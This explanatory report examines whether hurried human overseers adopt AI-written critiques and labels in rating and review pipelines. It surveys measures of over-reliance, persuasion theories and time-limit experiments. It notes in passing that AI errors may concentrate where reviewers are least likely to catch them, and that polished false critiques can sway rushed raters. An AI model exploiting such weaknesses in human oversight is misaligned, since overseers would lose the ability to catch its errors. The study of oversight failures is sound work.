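# Whether hurried human overseers adopt the views of AI-written critiques and labels

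## How AI drafts reach human overseers and how adoption is measured

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. An expert can take an hour to verify a change to a large program or a long answer full of factual claims, and AI systems produce such work faster than experts can read it. Developers therefore have an AI examine the work and show its findings to the person judging it. A person who simply adopts the AI's view adds no independent check, and people who are short of time may adopt more of it.

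Here, an overseer is any person whose judgment developers use to train, evaluate or monitor an AI system. Some overseers rate answers or label data; others, called red-teamers, try to make a model misbehave. An AI draft is any AI-written judgment that an overseer sees, such as a suggested label, verdict, rationale or critique (a text that points out flaws in the output under review). A blind judgment is one made without seeing the draft.

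Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" rather than "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also mean overseeing a very large number of inputs (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). The company's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), aims for a person's feedback on an AI output to be as good as if that person understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. It gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages. Lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but a second AI trained to find flaws could point to a few lines. A lawyer could then quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose, though the plan works only if the lawyer actually makes that judgment.

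Human judgments matter this much because developers use them to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what people would rate highly. The language model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, training rewards that error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fundamental limit of RLHF. The team trained critic models at OpenAI to help raters overcome it.

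AI systems now do much of the scoring. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI usually scores a model's actions in alignment training. Jain and colleagues point out that developers use human labels to train and check the AI raters, so one human label can shape a great many automated ones.

### One answer's path through a rating pipeline

In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, an evaluation workflow from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, an AI judge labels an application's answers before a human reviews them (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026). One of the four applications in the pilot was a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel policy. After the chatbot answers a test question, the AI judge attaches a candidate label to the whole answer or to each claim in it. The human reviewer then sees the answer with the relevant claims highlighted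 and the candidate labels beside them. The designers require the reviewer to pick a label from the full list rather than just click "approve", to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking.

The system stores the reviewer's label and then compares three AI judges with the stored labels. A judge may score the remaining answers only if its macro F1 (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight) exceeds 0.5. If no judge passes, the system withholds its automatic score. However, reviewers could see an AI judge's label when they gave their own. If a reviewer adopted a wrong label, a judge that makes the same mistake will look more reliable than it is. The pilot used a real oversight task and an AI draft, but it did not test time pressure or include a group of reviewers who worked without seeing the AI's label. It was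 a usability trial with eight testers and about 40 reviewed answers, and it did not establish whether the rule against one-click approval helps.

Other teams differ in when they show annotators the AI draft. For *RoboJudge* (2026), a model that scores AI-generated videos for robotics, three commercial models proposed scores and checklist labels, and annotators saw the averaged proposal from the start and corrected it. They also wrote short notes on the visual evidence, which one of the three models rewrote into reasoning used to train RoboJudge. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set of conversations with AI companions, an annotator labelled each conversation first, then revised the labels using model predictions as a reference. The revised labels became the ground truth. The team behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, also withheld the model's labels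 until the annotator had made a first judgment, citing anchoring, the tendency of an answer seen first to influence later judgments. All three teams used AI drafts in real labelling work, and none was trying to test time pressure.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to having people verify AI proposals at all. She argues that this causes anchoring, and that the errors compound when the labels are used to train or calibrate an AI judge. She grants that the safe way to remove anchoring leaves the expert with no support.

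The large developers know that raters may defer to AI-written critiques. Shah and colleagues call it natural to show raters these critiques, but warn that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. They add that raters who are tired or do not care may fall back on crude rules such as "longer is better". Their plan reports no experiment of its own that tests these expectations.

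OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to examine every proposed code change inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that "over reliance is a serious risk", since teams could take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz reports already seeing people come to rely on the reviewer as their means of verification. The company tracks how many problems get past review, and so far it sees fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. This is reassuring about the code but is little evidence of whether the engineers are still checking it.

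### Learning from a draft and adopting it

At OpenAI, authors respond to the reviewer's comments with a code change in 52.7% of cases. This figure counts both changes that engineers made after verifying the comment and changes they made because it seemed plausible. An engineer who traces the function and confirms the bug before fixing it has learned something from the comment. One who relies on plausibility has adopted the comment, and would have made the change even if it had been wrong.

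Checking whether a comment is sound can take real work. Trębacz recalls several comments that looked wrong until an hour of digging showed they were right. An engineer who doesn't have an hour has to accept or dismiss such a comment based on how plausible it seems.

An annotator who corrects an AI's score may still be influenced by it. Suppose an annotator who would have given a video 2 points sees a proposed score of 4 and changes it to 3. The AI's proposal has still raised the score by a point. This effect is called anchoring, and it differs from automation bias, in which the annotator would have accepted the 4.

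Researchers define over-reliance in several ways. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling, so a questionnaire about trust cannot measure it. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, lay out the eight combinations of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, each either right or wrong. When all three are wrong, the traditional method counts the case as over-reliance, even though the advice may have had no effect.

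Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones. They define over-reliance as doing worse with the AI draft than without it on items where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as still answering wrongly on items where the AI draft is right. They acknowledge that sorting items by the AI's final verdict is a limitation, because a draft with a wrong verdict can still contain good evidence that people can learn from.

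*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas for the simplest measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the person or the AI was right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement also doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who reached the same answer by themselves.

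Two finer measures take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures need a first answer from the person, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one before showing any advice. Committing to an answer first may protect people from over-reliance, so these experiments can understate over-reliance on a screen like the one in *RoboJudge*, where the suggestion is there from the start.

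For a screen of that kind, a study needs a blind comparison group that judges the same items, preferably with people randomly assigned to the groups. It also needs known answers, ideally from experts who never saw the AI draft. Experts who saw the draft may have adopted its errors, and the answer key would then count those errors as correct. The ground truth in *AICompanionBench* may have this problem, because the annotator had the model predictions at hand when settling it.

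Some oversight work has no correct answers to check against. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that annotators sometimes extend the designers' preferences to new cases, and that the literature mixes this role with others, usually without saying so. When the developer wants to learn a rater's own taste or values, a blind group can still show how much the draft changed people's answers, but nobody can score the change as right or wrong.

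### Gain, harm and the hurry effect

The adoption shift is how much more often people give the AI's answer when they have seen it than when they have not. Splitting the items by whether the AI was right shows what the shift is worth. Let q be the share of items on which the AI is right. On those items, the gain G is the accuracy of people with the draft minus the accuracy of the blind group. On the rest, the harm H is the blind group's accuracy minus the accuracy of people with the draft, so a positive H is over-reliance. The net effect on overall accuracy is

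qG − (1 − q)H.

An invented example shows how these can differ. There are 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 80% of the items, and unaided raters are right 70% of the time on every kind of item. When raters see the AI's draft, they are right on 85% of the items where the AI is right and on 50% of those where it is wrong.

| | Blind | With the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right (800 items) | 560 | 680 |
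| Correct where the AI is wrong (200 items) | 140 | 100 |
| Correct overall | 700 | 780 |
| Same answer as the AI | 620 | 780 |

Here G is 15 percentage points and H is 20, so the net effect is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but detection of AI errors falls from 70% to 50%, so 40 errors that blind raters would have caught now get through. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy will conclude that the assistant works. The assisted raters are also slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which scores 80%.

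In the table, agreement with the AI rises from 62% to 78%, an adoption shift of 16 points. Suppose other raters learn from the draft without adopting any more of its errors than the blind group makes. They are right on 90% of the items where the AI is right and stay at 70% where it is wrong. They agree with the AI on 720 + 60 = 780 items, as many as the raters in the table, but they get 860 answers right and catch as many AI errors as the blind group. Measuring agreement alone would therefore not distinguish them from the raters in the table.

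The harm is harder to see when the AI is more accurate. If q rises to 95% while G and H stay the same, the net effect grows to about 13 points, but raters still miss half of the AI's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with AI help, calls it a non-trivial problem to assist judges who know that an AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

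The example also assumes, too optimistically, that the AI's errors are as easy to spot as anything else. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Jain and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in fact-checking experiments, which used a real oversight task and ten forms of display but did not vary the time allowed. On sentences where the AI was unsure, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. A study that subtracts assisted accuracy on the AI's errors from blind accuracy on all items will therefore count the items' existing difficulty as an effect of the draft, so H requires a blind score on the same items.

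The hurry effect is H under a time limit minus H without one. Measuring it requires blind and assisted conditions, each with and without a time limit. Suppose that a time limit in the invented example cuts assisted accuracy on the AI's errors from 50% to 40%. If blind accuracy on those items also falls, from 70% to 60%, H is still 20 points and the hurry effect is zero, because the time limit has lowered accuracy without making raters rely more on the AI. If blind accuracy stays at 70%, H rises to 30 points and the hurry effect is 10 points. A study that applies the time limit only to assisted raters would find the same drop in both cases and could not distinguish between them.

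## Why shortage of time might make people easier to persuade

We should expect a positive hurry effect only if there is a reason why lack of time would favour the AI draft in particular. Most of the proposed reasons come from psychologists who studied persuasion between the 1970s and the early 1990s, using students, recorded speeches and crime reports. Their experiments had no AI draft and no real oversight task, and few had a time limit. They provide mechanisms and predictions, but no estimate of how large the effect would be for a rater.

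### Arguments and cues

The best-known account is the elaboration likelihood model, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986). It assumes that people want to hold correct views but cannot examine every message they meet. Elaboration means how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. It ranges from no thought to a full examination of every argument, and it depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the issue affects readers personally. Ability depends on what readers know, how clear the text is and whether anything distracts them.

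When people are both motivated and able to think about a message, the merits of its arguments decide whether it persuades them. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on cues, which are features that can sway a reader who has not weighed the arguments. The source's expertise is one cue and the number of arguments is another. In an AI-written critique, the likely cues are its length, its fluent prose and the model's reputation.

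Shortage of time mainly lowers people's ability to weigh arguments. Petty and Cacioppo describe a reader who wants to weigh them but can't, and who may have to fall back on shortcuts based on cues. By that reasoning, a conscientious rater with ninety seconds may rely on cues much as a bored rater with an hour would.

The classic experiment, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), varied motivation. It had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a speech arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Half heard that the exam might start the next year, and half that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The speech had a strong and a weak version, each with eight arguments. The strong version cited statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities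 that had adopted the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, including one about a friend of the speech's author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the speech either to a high-school class or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam in standard scores, where higher means more favourable.

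| | Strong speech, expert source | Strong speech, non-expert source | Weak speech, expert source | Weak speech, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Change in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam would affect, strong arguments raised the average score by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, and an expert source raised it by about 0.1. Among students whom it would not affect, strong arguments raised the score by about 0.3 and an expert source by about 0.7. The unaffected students liked the commission's weak speech more than the affected students did, and liked its strong speech less. Neither of these two differences is statistically significant on its own, but the overall shift in influence from the arguments to the source is.

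The uninvolved students also recalled as many arguments as the involved students did, but they seem not to have evaluated those arguments. A rater's ability to repeat a critique is therefore poor evidence that the rater has checked it.

### Thinking until confident enough

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model describes a similar division but puts more weight on the reader's choice. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) treats this as a trade-off between effort and reliability. Rules of thumb take less effort, but people who depend on them too much will wrongly accept some conclusions and wrongly reject others.

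In later versions of the model, people stop thinking once they are as confident as the task seems to require. A deadline can make them stop sooner. A trusted AI draft can also shorten their thinking, because it may give a rater the required confidence immediately. Such a rater would stop before the deadline, so removing the time limit would change little.

In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for sleeping less or for a three-term year. The administrator had just praised or insulted undergraduates, and gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while the rest expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic moved further towards the administrator's view when there were six arguments, however likable the administrator was. The rest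 moved further when the administrator was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

But when Chaiken tested directly whether the effects of likability and number of arguments differed between the two groups, neither difference was statistically significant. A second experiment with 80 students gave a firmer result. It compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Students whom the proposal would not affect moved 4.68 points on a 15-point scale for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Among students whom it might affect, the unlikable speaker with five arguments was slightly more persuasive, though not significantly so.

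Petty and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since a reader can notice that a message has six arguments without thinking about any of them. They therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. An AI critique that lists six problems may likewise look convincing simply because the list is long. If a study finds that raters agree more with longer critiques, that finding doesn't show whether they thought about the points or just noticed how many there were.

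### What hurry should do to good and bad critiques

These theories predict that hurry can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on how strong the arguments are. The clearest early evidence came from studies of distraction. *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) reported experiments in which people received messages with strong or weak arguments while a second task took up part of their attention. Distraction made the weak messages more persuasive and the strong ones less so.

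Distraction affects persuasion by interrupting the thoughts that a message provokes. A careful reader thinks of objections to a weak argument and further reasons to agree with a strong one, and distraction prevents some of both. If lack of time works in the same way, good and bad critiques should differ less in how much they persuade hurried overseers.

Suppose a rater is reviewing a short program that should list a customer's ten most recent orders. One AI critique, two clumsy lines long, correctly points out that the loop stops one step early and returns only nine. Another, four polished paragraphs long, wrongly claims that the program will crash for a customer with no orders, and proposes a fix. The program's first line already handles that case. With ten minutes, the rater can trace the code, accept the clumsy critique and reject the polished one. One minute is too short to check either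 claim, but the rater can still see which critique is better written.

Suppose raters see 100 sound critiques and 100 false ones. Unhurried raters accept 85 of the sound critiques and 30 of the false ones, while hurried raters accept 65 and 50. Both groups accept 115 critiques in total, so anyone who tracks only the acceptance rate will see no effect of hurry, even though the gap between the number of sound and false critiques accepted has shrunk from 55 to 15.

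Total acceptance need not stay level like this, and which way it moves depends on the cue raters use. If they go by the AI's good reputation, they may accept more critiques of both kinds when hurried, and if they distrust the AI, they may dismiss more of both. The models firmly predict only that the gap in acceptance between the two kinds narrows.

An experiment with news headlines fits this prediction, although its participants saw no AI draft and were not overseeing an AI. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) reports that people judging whether headlines were true, a task that resembles fact-checking, were 72.7% accurate without time pressure and 69.6% accurate with it. Time pressure made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to call a headline true. The loss of about three percentage points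 is small, and a headline contains far fewer persuasive cues than a four-paragraph critique.

### Believing first and rejecting later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes time and effort. If so, hurry would make people more likely to accept what they are told. Gilbert traced the idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* describes the Cartesian version in terms of memory tags, with a remembered claim tagged "true", tagged "false" or not yet tagged. Gilbert's account has no neutral state, so a claim counts as true until the person marks it false.

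Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this by interrupting people as they processed statements that the researchers identified as true or false. Interruption led people to mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

The later studies tested whether such errors affect decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) ran two experiments in which people read false information about a criminal defendant, some while busy with another task. In a third, people read false information about a college student, some under time pressure. The busy or hurried participants believed the false information and used it when recommending a sentence or saying how much they liked the student.

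In a sentencing experiment described on the website Read the Sequences, participants read crime reports in which some statements were labelled false. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in numbers crawling across the screen. These busy participants recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Participants who could ignore the digits recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years in the same two cases.

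Gilbert's theory and the elaboration likelihood model both predict that hurried raters will accept more false critiques, but they differ on sound ones. In Gilbert's theory, people believe a claim first and can reject it only in a second step, so hurry should not change how often they accept sound critiques. In the elaboration likelihood model, people need time to appreciate a good argument, so hurried raters should accept fewer sound critiques. An experiment that showed hurried raters only false critiques could not distinguish between the two theories.

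The sentencing experiment is also an imperfect model of rating. Its participants learned from a label which statements were false and only had to apply that knowledge, whereas a rater has to discover that a critique is false. Still, the result suggests that one common safeguard, a notice that the AI's critiques may contain errors, might do little for someone too busy to use it.

*Descartes Versus Spinoza* (Street and Richardson, 2015) questions whether the evidence shows automatic belief, because the studies behind the supposed bias towards truth let participants answer only "true" or "false". Undecided participants still had to pick one, and a guess of "true" would look like belief. The headline experiment also fits poorly with a general tendency to accept claims, since time pressure did not make people call more headlines true.

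*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* nonetheless applies Gilbert's model to AI-written text, and suggests that readers short of time may never get past automatic acceptance. This is a plausible extension of a disputed theory, and it needs a test that varies both how much time readers have and whether the text is true.

### What happens to "I don't know"

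An "unsure" button might help if forced choices create part of the problem, but people may seldom press it when an AI's answer is in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used almost always got wrong. The AI's suggested answers served as drafts, but the experiments had no time limit and no oversight task.

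In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. The last experiment is more like a rating screen, because the AI's answer appeared automatically. There, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. So people took the AI's answer both when they would otherwise have declined to answer and, in some cases, when they would have answered correctly unaided. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was about 30 on a 100-point scale without AI and about 76 with it.

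In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, they still declined only 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time, so they lost 6 or 7 cents per question on average. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The result is surprising because, in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Shaw and Nave had already reported what they call "cognitive surrender" to a mistaken AI, but they did not record whether people would decline to answer.

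This suggests that raters may adopt an AI's view in ways that ordinary accuracy scores can fail to detect. When a rater says "I can't tell", the developer can send the item to someone with more time or knowledge. If the AI's draft leads an unsure rater to give a confident label instead, the developer doesn't learn that the rater was unsure, even if the label is right.

### Accepting a draft to save effort

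A less worrying reading of these results is that an AI draft is usually worth following if the AI is usually right and checking it takes time or effort. The persuasion theorists largely accept this. Petty and Cacioppo quote an earlier paper's remark that it may be irrational to scrutinise every opposing message one receives in a day, and Chaiken's trade-off between effort and reliability follows the same logic. Vasconcelos and colleagues applied it to AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), arguing that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits.

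A small calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the draft is right, d the chance that a check would catch an error, L the rater's loss from submitting an error and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − p)dL > c.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and each submitted error costs the rater $1. A check then saves the rater 4 cents on average. If it takes two minutes and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so the rater does better by accepting the draft without checking it. A time limit makes checking even less worthwhile, because time spent on one item is taken from the others, and a rushed check is less likely to find an error.

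A rater can skip the check to save time without being persuaded by the critique. That rater may say so if asked, whereas someone won over by a fluent critique will think it is correct. Skipping the check can also be sensible for the rater but bad for the developer. When a human label helps to train or test an automated rater, an error can cost the developer far more than $1, and the human rater does not take this larger loss into account.

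Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and they chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out this explanation. This worked only partly, because participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen this way. Several leading models of the time often answered most of the questions correctly, though all failed on the hardest, so a person used to those models had some reason to trust the answer on the screen. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

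The effect of the payments gives the effort-saving account some support. In the fourth experiment, people who stood to win or lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 among the rest, and they were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. So people could resist the AI when money was at stake, but their accuracy remained well below the roughly 27% that people achieved without any AI. Small stakes may explain part of that shortfall. Misplaced trust in the AI probably explains much of the rest, and paying for accuracy does not correct that trust unless people also learn how often the AI is wrong.

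### One process or two

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson objected to dividing persuasion into two processes. They argued in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from both in the same way. "An expert says so" supports a conclusion for someone who believes experts are usually right, just as a statistic supports it for someone who believes the statistic is relevant. They also argued that the cues in the classic experiments tended to be short and simple and the arguments long and complicated, so readers who made little effort relied on the cues because they were easier to use.

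Petty and Cacioppo already accepted that the same feature of a message can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. In their example of a cigarette advertisement, rugged mountain scenery is a relevant argument for a teenager who smokes to look tough, but only a cue for an older person who does not smoke. They still kept the distinction between arguments and cues because they thought it matters whether a person has examined the merits of a claim.

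The disagreement matters in practice. If hurried people favour cues as such, a sound critique is at a disadvantage whenever it is poorly presented. If they favour whatever is quick to process, a sound critique can do well under a time limit as long as the rater can verify its point quickly, for instance by checking a single line of code.

The table applies each account to the two critiques of the order-listing program, assuming the rater does not already strongly distrust the AI.

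| Account | Clumsy but sound critique, under a time limit | Polished but false critique, under a time limit | What else should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model | Acceptance falls, unless a cue such as the AI's reputation supports it | Acceptance rises | Fluency, length and source gain influence as argument quality loses it |
| Heuristic-systematic model | Acceptance depends on the rater's rule of thumb | Acceptance rises if the rule favours polish or trust in AI | The time limit matters less if the draft had already made the rater confident enough to stop |
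| Belief before rejection (Gilbert) | Acceptance stays the same | Acceptance rises | Warnings about errors help little if the rater is too busy to apply them |
| Saving effort | Acceptance rises if the AI is usually right | Acceptance rises | The effect shrinks when accuracy pays or checking is cheap |
| Single process (Kruglanski) | Acceptance holds up if the rater can verify the point quickly | Acceptance rises if the error takes time to find | Ease of processing matters, whether the evidence is a cue or an argument |

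## What experiments with time limits find

Under a time limit, people's unaided judgment may get worse, they may consult an AI more often, and they may follow more of its wrong advice. Several research groups have varied the time allowed while people received AI advice. Their experiments combine time pressure with AI input, as hurried oversight does, but no participants rated, labelled or red-teamed an AI's output.

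### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

The second of three studies in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of hurry. All three studies used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. On the same page, most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short justification.

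Study 1 had no time limit. The 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so the gain G was 25 percentage points and the harm H was 14. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on people who read its answer was probably larger.

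When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure includes people who would have given the same tempting answer without the chatbot, and H accounts for this.

Study 2 added a time limit. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. At a random point in the series, everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot, and their results give a blind score for each group.

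| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when they consulted it and it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when they consulted it and it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit clearly hurt unaided reasoning, but hurried people did not consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong advice. They followed less of its correct advice, though the difference between the two declines is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

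When Shaw and Nave pooled the data from all three studies, the time limit lowered unaided accuracy by 13.5 points and accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong by 11.3 points. H therefore shrank slightly, giving a hurry effect of about −2 points. This estimate is rough because each hurried participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, and the standard error of the 32.6% is 3.1 points. A true hurry effect of five points in either direction would fit the data.

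Scores also had little room to fall. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was 20.4% without the limit and 12.1% with it. Measured in odds rather than percentage points, a wrong chatbot had about the same effect with and without the limit, cutting the odds of a right answer to roughly a quarter of the blind odds.

One result from the pooled analysis points the other way. When people consulted a wrong chatbot, they could adopt its answer, reject it and solve the puzzle, or reject it and still get the puzzle wrong. Under the time limit, successful rejections fell by about 12 points to 6.2% of these cases, and failed rejections rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. Adoption rose relative to successful rejection (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), and Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that time pressure increases "cognitive surrender",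 their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the rise in failed rejections offsets most of the drop in successful ones, and people who failed in this way had not adopted the chatbot's answer. A rater choosing between two labels could not fail like this, because rejecting the wrong label leaves only the right one.

### Timeouts and the cost of asking

Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, which lowers every accuracy figure under the limit, including the blind one. The drop may be larger when the chatbot is available, because opening it, typing a question and reading the reply use up part of the 30 seconds.

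Timeouts may also hide some adoption. If one in ten consulted puzzles ended without an answer and these were counted as not following the chatbot, then 72.3% of all consulted puzzles would be about 80% of the ones people answered, compared with 74.6% in the group without a limit. The pooled analysis does imply 80% (what remains after the 6.2% and the 13.8%), and a different treatment of timeouts could explain why this is higher than 72.3%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a small rise in how often people follow wrong advice, but not a large one.

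The choice to consult matters more for oversight. People who use some of their 30 seconds to consult a chatbot may be the ones most inclined to use its answer, or the ones who are most stuck. A time limit can change who consults it, so the follow rates with and without the limit compare two self-selected sets of cases. If the consultation rates in the table also hold for the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people asked for and adopted a wrong answer on about 40% of those puzzles without the limit and 36% with it. A rater whose screen already shows a suggested label doesn't have to ask for one, and accepting it is the fastest option.

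### Pay and feedback

Study 3 used the chatbot but set no time limit. Some of its 450 participants worked under ordinary conditions. The others earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Together, pay and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that participants rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right advice they followed from 87.6% to 92.2%. This suggests that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just trusting the chatbot less.

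This is a bigger improvement than Marcoccia and colleagues got from payment alone in their film-question experiments. The difference fits the idea that people need to learn how often the AI is wrong, but Study 3 cannot confirm this idea because the same people received both the money and the feedback.

Pay and feedback raised accuracy on puzzles with a wrong chatbot from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they raised blind accuracy, without the chatbot, even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. H, the gap between the two, therefore grew from about 12 points to about 19. The pooled analysis suggests a smaller rise of about 4 points, and neither figure is precise because each person did only one blind puzzle. Still, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy at least as much for motivated people as for unmotivated people, because motivated people were more accurate without it.

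### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, did not let participants choose whether to consult the AI, and varied when its advice appeared. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that made use of the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a one-line reason.

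Some participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without help, and a smaller group had no AI at all. Participants under time pressure had a 60-second countdown for each alien, then 20 seconds to revise if they had answered before seeing the recommendation. They could go over time.

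In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. When the advice came first, people without timers adopted 41% of the recommendations that were wrong or second-best, and people with timers adopted 59% (p = 0.008). When people answered before seeing the advice, they adopted 36% without timers and 44% with them, a rise that Swaroop and colleagues call marginal.

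This 18-point rise is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that hurry makes people adopt more bad advice, but it does not establish that hurry has this effect. Half of the bad recommendations were for a medicine that worked, but less well than another. Hurried people without an AI might also stop at the first medicine that works, and the group without AI has no comparable score to show how often they did. That group's overall score fell from 66% to 51% under time pressure, though it had only about 20 people in each condition. So worse unaided judgment probably explains at least some of the rise.

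Among people who saw the advice first, the timers lowered the overall score only slightly, from 77% to 74%, while cutting the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41. These people took more of the AI's advice, which was right often enough to nearly make up for their thinking less.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Participants adopted bad advice shown first 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. People who had worked against the timer kept up the pace after it disappeared, which made the blocks without timers a flawed comparison. If raters behave like this, lifting a deadline for a day would be a poor way to measure its effect.

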